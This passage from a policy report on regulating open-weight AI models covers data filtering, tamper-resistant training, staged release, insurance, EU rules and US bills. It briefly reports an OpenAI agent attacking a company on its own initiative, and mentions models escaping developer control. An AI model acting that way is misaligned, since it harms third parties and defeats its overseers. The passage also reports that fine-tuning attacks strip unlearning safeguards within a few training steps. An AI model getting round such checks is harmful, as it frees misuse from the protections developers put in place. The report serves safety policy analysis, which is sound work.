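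Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may learn from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless ones.

How well filtering training data works also depends on the kind of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, the effect seems to last when filtering removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a habit such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It would hardly help with fraud, because a model that can write a polite email from a supplier can also write a fake one, and developers won't remove all polite emails from the training data.

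### Training that resists tampering

Another approach is to train the model on unfiltered data, then train it to suppress dangerous knowledge in a way that survives later changes. This would cost less than retraining on filtered data, and a developer could apply it to a finished model.

Attempts to build safeguards that withstand further training have mostly failed so far. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested that method and one other, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. They warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

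Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried 11 kinds of attack on models that developers had trained to forget dangerous material. Six of these involved tampering with the model itself. They could undo even the best forgetting methods within 16 training steps, compared with the 10,000 that filtered models withstood. The two experiments aren't identical, but their differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that current forgetting methods fail within minutes.

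*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a promising result. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model to suppress an ability, then trained a fresh model to copy its answers. The copy learned the useful behaviour but not the suppressed ability. On small language and arithmetic tasks, retraining the copy to regain that ability was about as hard as retraining a model that had only ever seen perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60–80% as much computing. That is still a lot of computing for a frontier model, but the method might suit a developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after training.

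A regulator could reasonably require filtering for biological weapons today and ask for evidence that it worked. Requiring "tamper-resistant" safeguards would be premature, because either nobody could comply or developers would cite tests of safeguards that a better attacker would defeat.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own service first, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights later. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest model in February and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

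Moonshot released K3 and K3.1 Pro in much the same way. However, it had announced the release dates for the weights in advance, and releasing a model in stages is a safeguard only if the developer is willing to cancel the next stage.

Even a short stage can find rare accidents. If a dangerous failure happens in a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing at least one in N requests is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

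Testers need to run about three million requests to have a 95% chance of triggering a failure at least once if it happens once in a million requests. Someone still has to recognise the failure among millions of other responses.

Staged release is much worse at predicting deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants to remove the safeguards has good reason to wait for the weights, and if the developer bans people during the first stage, careful users will learn to wait. Staged release is probably more valuable for giving defenders the model early, since they can use those weeks to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.

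### Insurance or a bond

A government could also make developers show, before release, that they can pay for serious harm. A company that launches a rocket in the United States, for example, generally has to insure against claims by bystanders for the largest loss the regulator considers plausible, up to $500 million. Like a developer that publishes weights, the company can do little to reverse its decision once it has acted.

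Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets wants to publish a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The developer can lose only its $50 million, so its expected loss is at most $500,000. If it had to insure the full billion, a fair premium would be $10 million, and it might decide to keep the weights private or pay for better tests.

That assumes victims can prove which model caused the damage. If they can do so only 20% of the time, the fair premium falls to $2 million. Insurance solves the problem of a developer that can't pay, but damages claims over released weights remain hard to prove.

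A bond is money that the developer deposits and gets back if nothing goes wrong. American mining companies post bonds before they dig and recover them after restoring the land. For model weights, there is no obvious date to return the money, because a copy can still cause harm ten years after release. A regulator could hold the bond for a set period, perhaps until much better models are freely available, but the choice would be fairly arbitrary.

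Insurers would also have trouble setting a price because they have so few past losses to base it on. They might refuse to cover a new model, which would effectively ban it even though no one in government had decided to. Requiring insurance only for models that fail a tampering test would spare most developers this problem.

### What the EU already requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators and customers that the Act requires of other developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

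Besides reporting incidents, the developer of such a model must then do three things:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at European level.
- Protect the model, and the machines it is on, against theft and tampering.

The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. These rules do not require the developer to get permission before publishing.

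The voluntary Code of Practice explains how these duties apply to open weights. Developers that sign it must use safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model. The code gives retraining attacks as an example of what those safeguards may face. It lists measures such as filtering data and holding back the weights at first. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before it goes on the market.

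The security duties in the Code end when the developer publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. This second exemption makes sense as a rule about theft, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with existing models, because each public release reduces what the next developer has to do.

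The EU rightly asks whether an open-weight model will be safe after people change it. The developer makes the first assessment itself. The Commission can examine that assessment and fine the company, but if the weights have been published, the model may already have spread by then.

### The American proposals

The United States has no comparable statute, but its government already has some influence over releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models as a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers. Open-weight developers who haven't seen the framework can't easily comply with it.

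Pressure for a statute grew after the July attack. In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress to require models to pass tests before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The advocacy group ARI and other organisations told Senate leaders that the government should set the standards and require independent evaluations (ARI, 2026).

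Three competing bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the newest, the SAFE AI Act, on 2 December (Targeted News Service). It is the only one of the three with both Democratic and Republican sponsors.

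| Proposal | Who tests the model | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks it as unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | It withholds the approval that every advanced model needs |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | It blocks a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
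| Senate talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Disputed | It blocks an unsafe model, and the company can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Evaluators, who need no licence | It persuades a court that catastrophe is imminent |

FRONTIER began as part of a broader bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the July version as a proposal for audits and transparency reports, so the revised version, which includes the power to block models, is considerably stronger.

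According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), Anthropic's draft AI safety bill covers models that could kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from their developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates made the same complaint and that Anthropic will rewrite part of the draft.

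SAFE would let states pass stricter laws. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Most of this debate is about companies that run their own models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would cover only the most advanced models, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Their leading models are all closed. If "most advanced" means near the frontier, an open-weight model six months behind might never qualify, even if it has every capability that made last spring's closed models alarming. A threshold based on what a model can do would eventually cover it.

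### Would SAFE require permission to publish?

Under SAFE, a model must go through government testing and meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can then block it. Opponents are therefore partly right that developers would need the government's permission to publish weights, though Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR, not SAFE, as the full licensing system. Opponents also say that developers would have to answer for whatever other people later made from the weights.

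For a closed model, needing approval differs from facing a possible veto, because officials can change their minds after launch. The difference nearly vanishes for open weights, because officials have to use the veto before publication and a cautious developer would wait for a clear answer. So SAFE wouldn't formally require a licence, but it would probably feel like a licence requirement to developers of the models it covers.

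The second claim is harder to support. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits an agent that attacks a company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did in July. It fits much less well when a criminal retrains a published model to break into hospitals, because the criminal intended the attack and the developer could say that the altered model was no longer its own. A court could still hold the developer liable, particularly if the modification was light and changed nothing relevant. Congress could prevent years of argument by specifying how much modification makes a model somebody else's, as the EU's guidelines try to do.

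Timing is a bigger practical weakness. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most of SAFE's other measures would start only after 18 months. At its current pace, Moonshot would publish about three major models in that time.

### Would a licence to publish breach the First Amendment?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech at all, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

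The best precedent for developers comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to share ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion and provided no prompt court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it decided to rehear the case, so the opinion isn't binding, but the Sixth Circuit also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

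Model weights fit less easily under the legal protection for code as speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn a method the way a programmer reads source code. Protection for code also has limits. In 2001, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government that blocked a model for its ability to hack could make the same argument, but it would have a much weaker case if it blocked a model for the political views in its output.

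If weights are speech, the details of the licensing system are crucial. The Supreme Court set the usual test in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Later decisions relax the test for permits that don't depend on what people say.

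MONITOR's approval requirement would be the most vulnerable to such a challenge. The Senate proposal allows a company to go to court, but the company may have to bring the suit itself. Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove its case to a judge first. Safety advocates dislike that feature, but it is also the most likely to survive. A compromise might let officials delay publication for, say, 60 days while they test a model, and require a court order for any further delay. Sixty days would be long enough to retrain a model for hacking and see what it can do.

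Moonshot probably couldn't rely on the First Amendment, because it is a foreign company operating abroad. Hugging Face and Americans who wanted to download the model might be able to, since the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information from abroad.

### The case against restricting publication

More than 250 organisations joined Nvidia and Microsoft this summer in a letter defending open weights. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that they asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed that they hadn't, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while trying to ban everything that makes open models good.

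The best argument against restriction is that if American rules delay an American model, many of its would-be users will download a Chinese one that the US government has not tested. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI.

Suppose that an American open-weight model would lead to a serious misuse by a fraction a of its users, and that the foreign alternative would do so for a larger fraction f. If the government blocks the American model and a share m of its users switch, blocking makes things worse when

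m × f > a, or m > a/f

If the American model leads to one serious misuse per 100,000 users and the foreign model leads to three, blocking the American model increases serious misuse when more than a third of its users switch to the foreign one. These rates are invented, but enough users could easily switch when the foreign model is free and nearly as good. A rule that makes American models slightly safer with little burden is therefore much easier to defend than one that keeps them off the market.

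The argument fails if users have no comparable model to switch to. It also weakens if the foreign model is no more dangerous than the American one, because blocking the American model then can't increase misuse, however many users switch. By blocking the first release of a model with a serious new ability, the government would gain time, and it would have to weigh the number of months gained against the drawbacks of the delay.

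Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, instead concludes from the popularity of Chinese models that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection for developers that meet set conditions. If those conditions included tampering tests and filtering for biological weapons, developers would have a reason to do both without a regulator approving each release. Developers could still forgo the protection and publish without the tests, though, and those developers might be the ones to worry about.

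The other strong objection is that small developers may be unable to meet such requirements. A $2 million evaluation is a minor expense for a company that spends $500 million on training, but it would end a university project that fine-tunes an existing model for $5,000. Slater points out that lawmakers too often assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. In open development, dozens of people may have contributed to a merged model, and perhaps none of them has the money or the information to certify it.

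Thresholds can solve most of this if they apply to the original developer of a highly capable model and exempt ordinary fine-tuning. But a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training will miss small models that learn dangerous skills with little computation, and one based on ability requires somebody to pay for a test to find out whether the rules apply. A government laboratory could run a quick first test for free, so a small developer would pay the full cost only if its model turned out to be dangerous.
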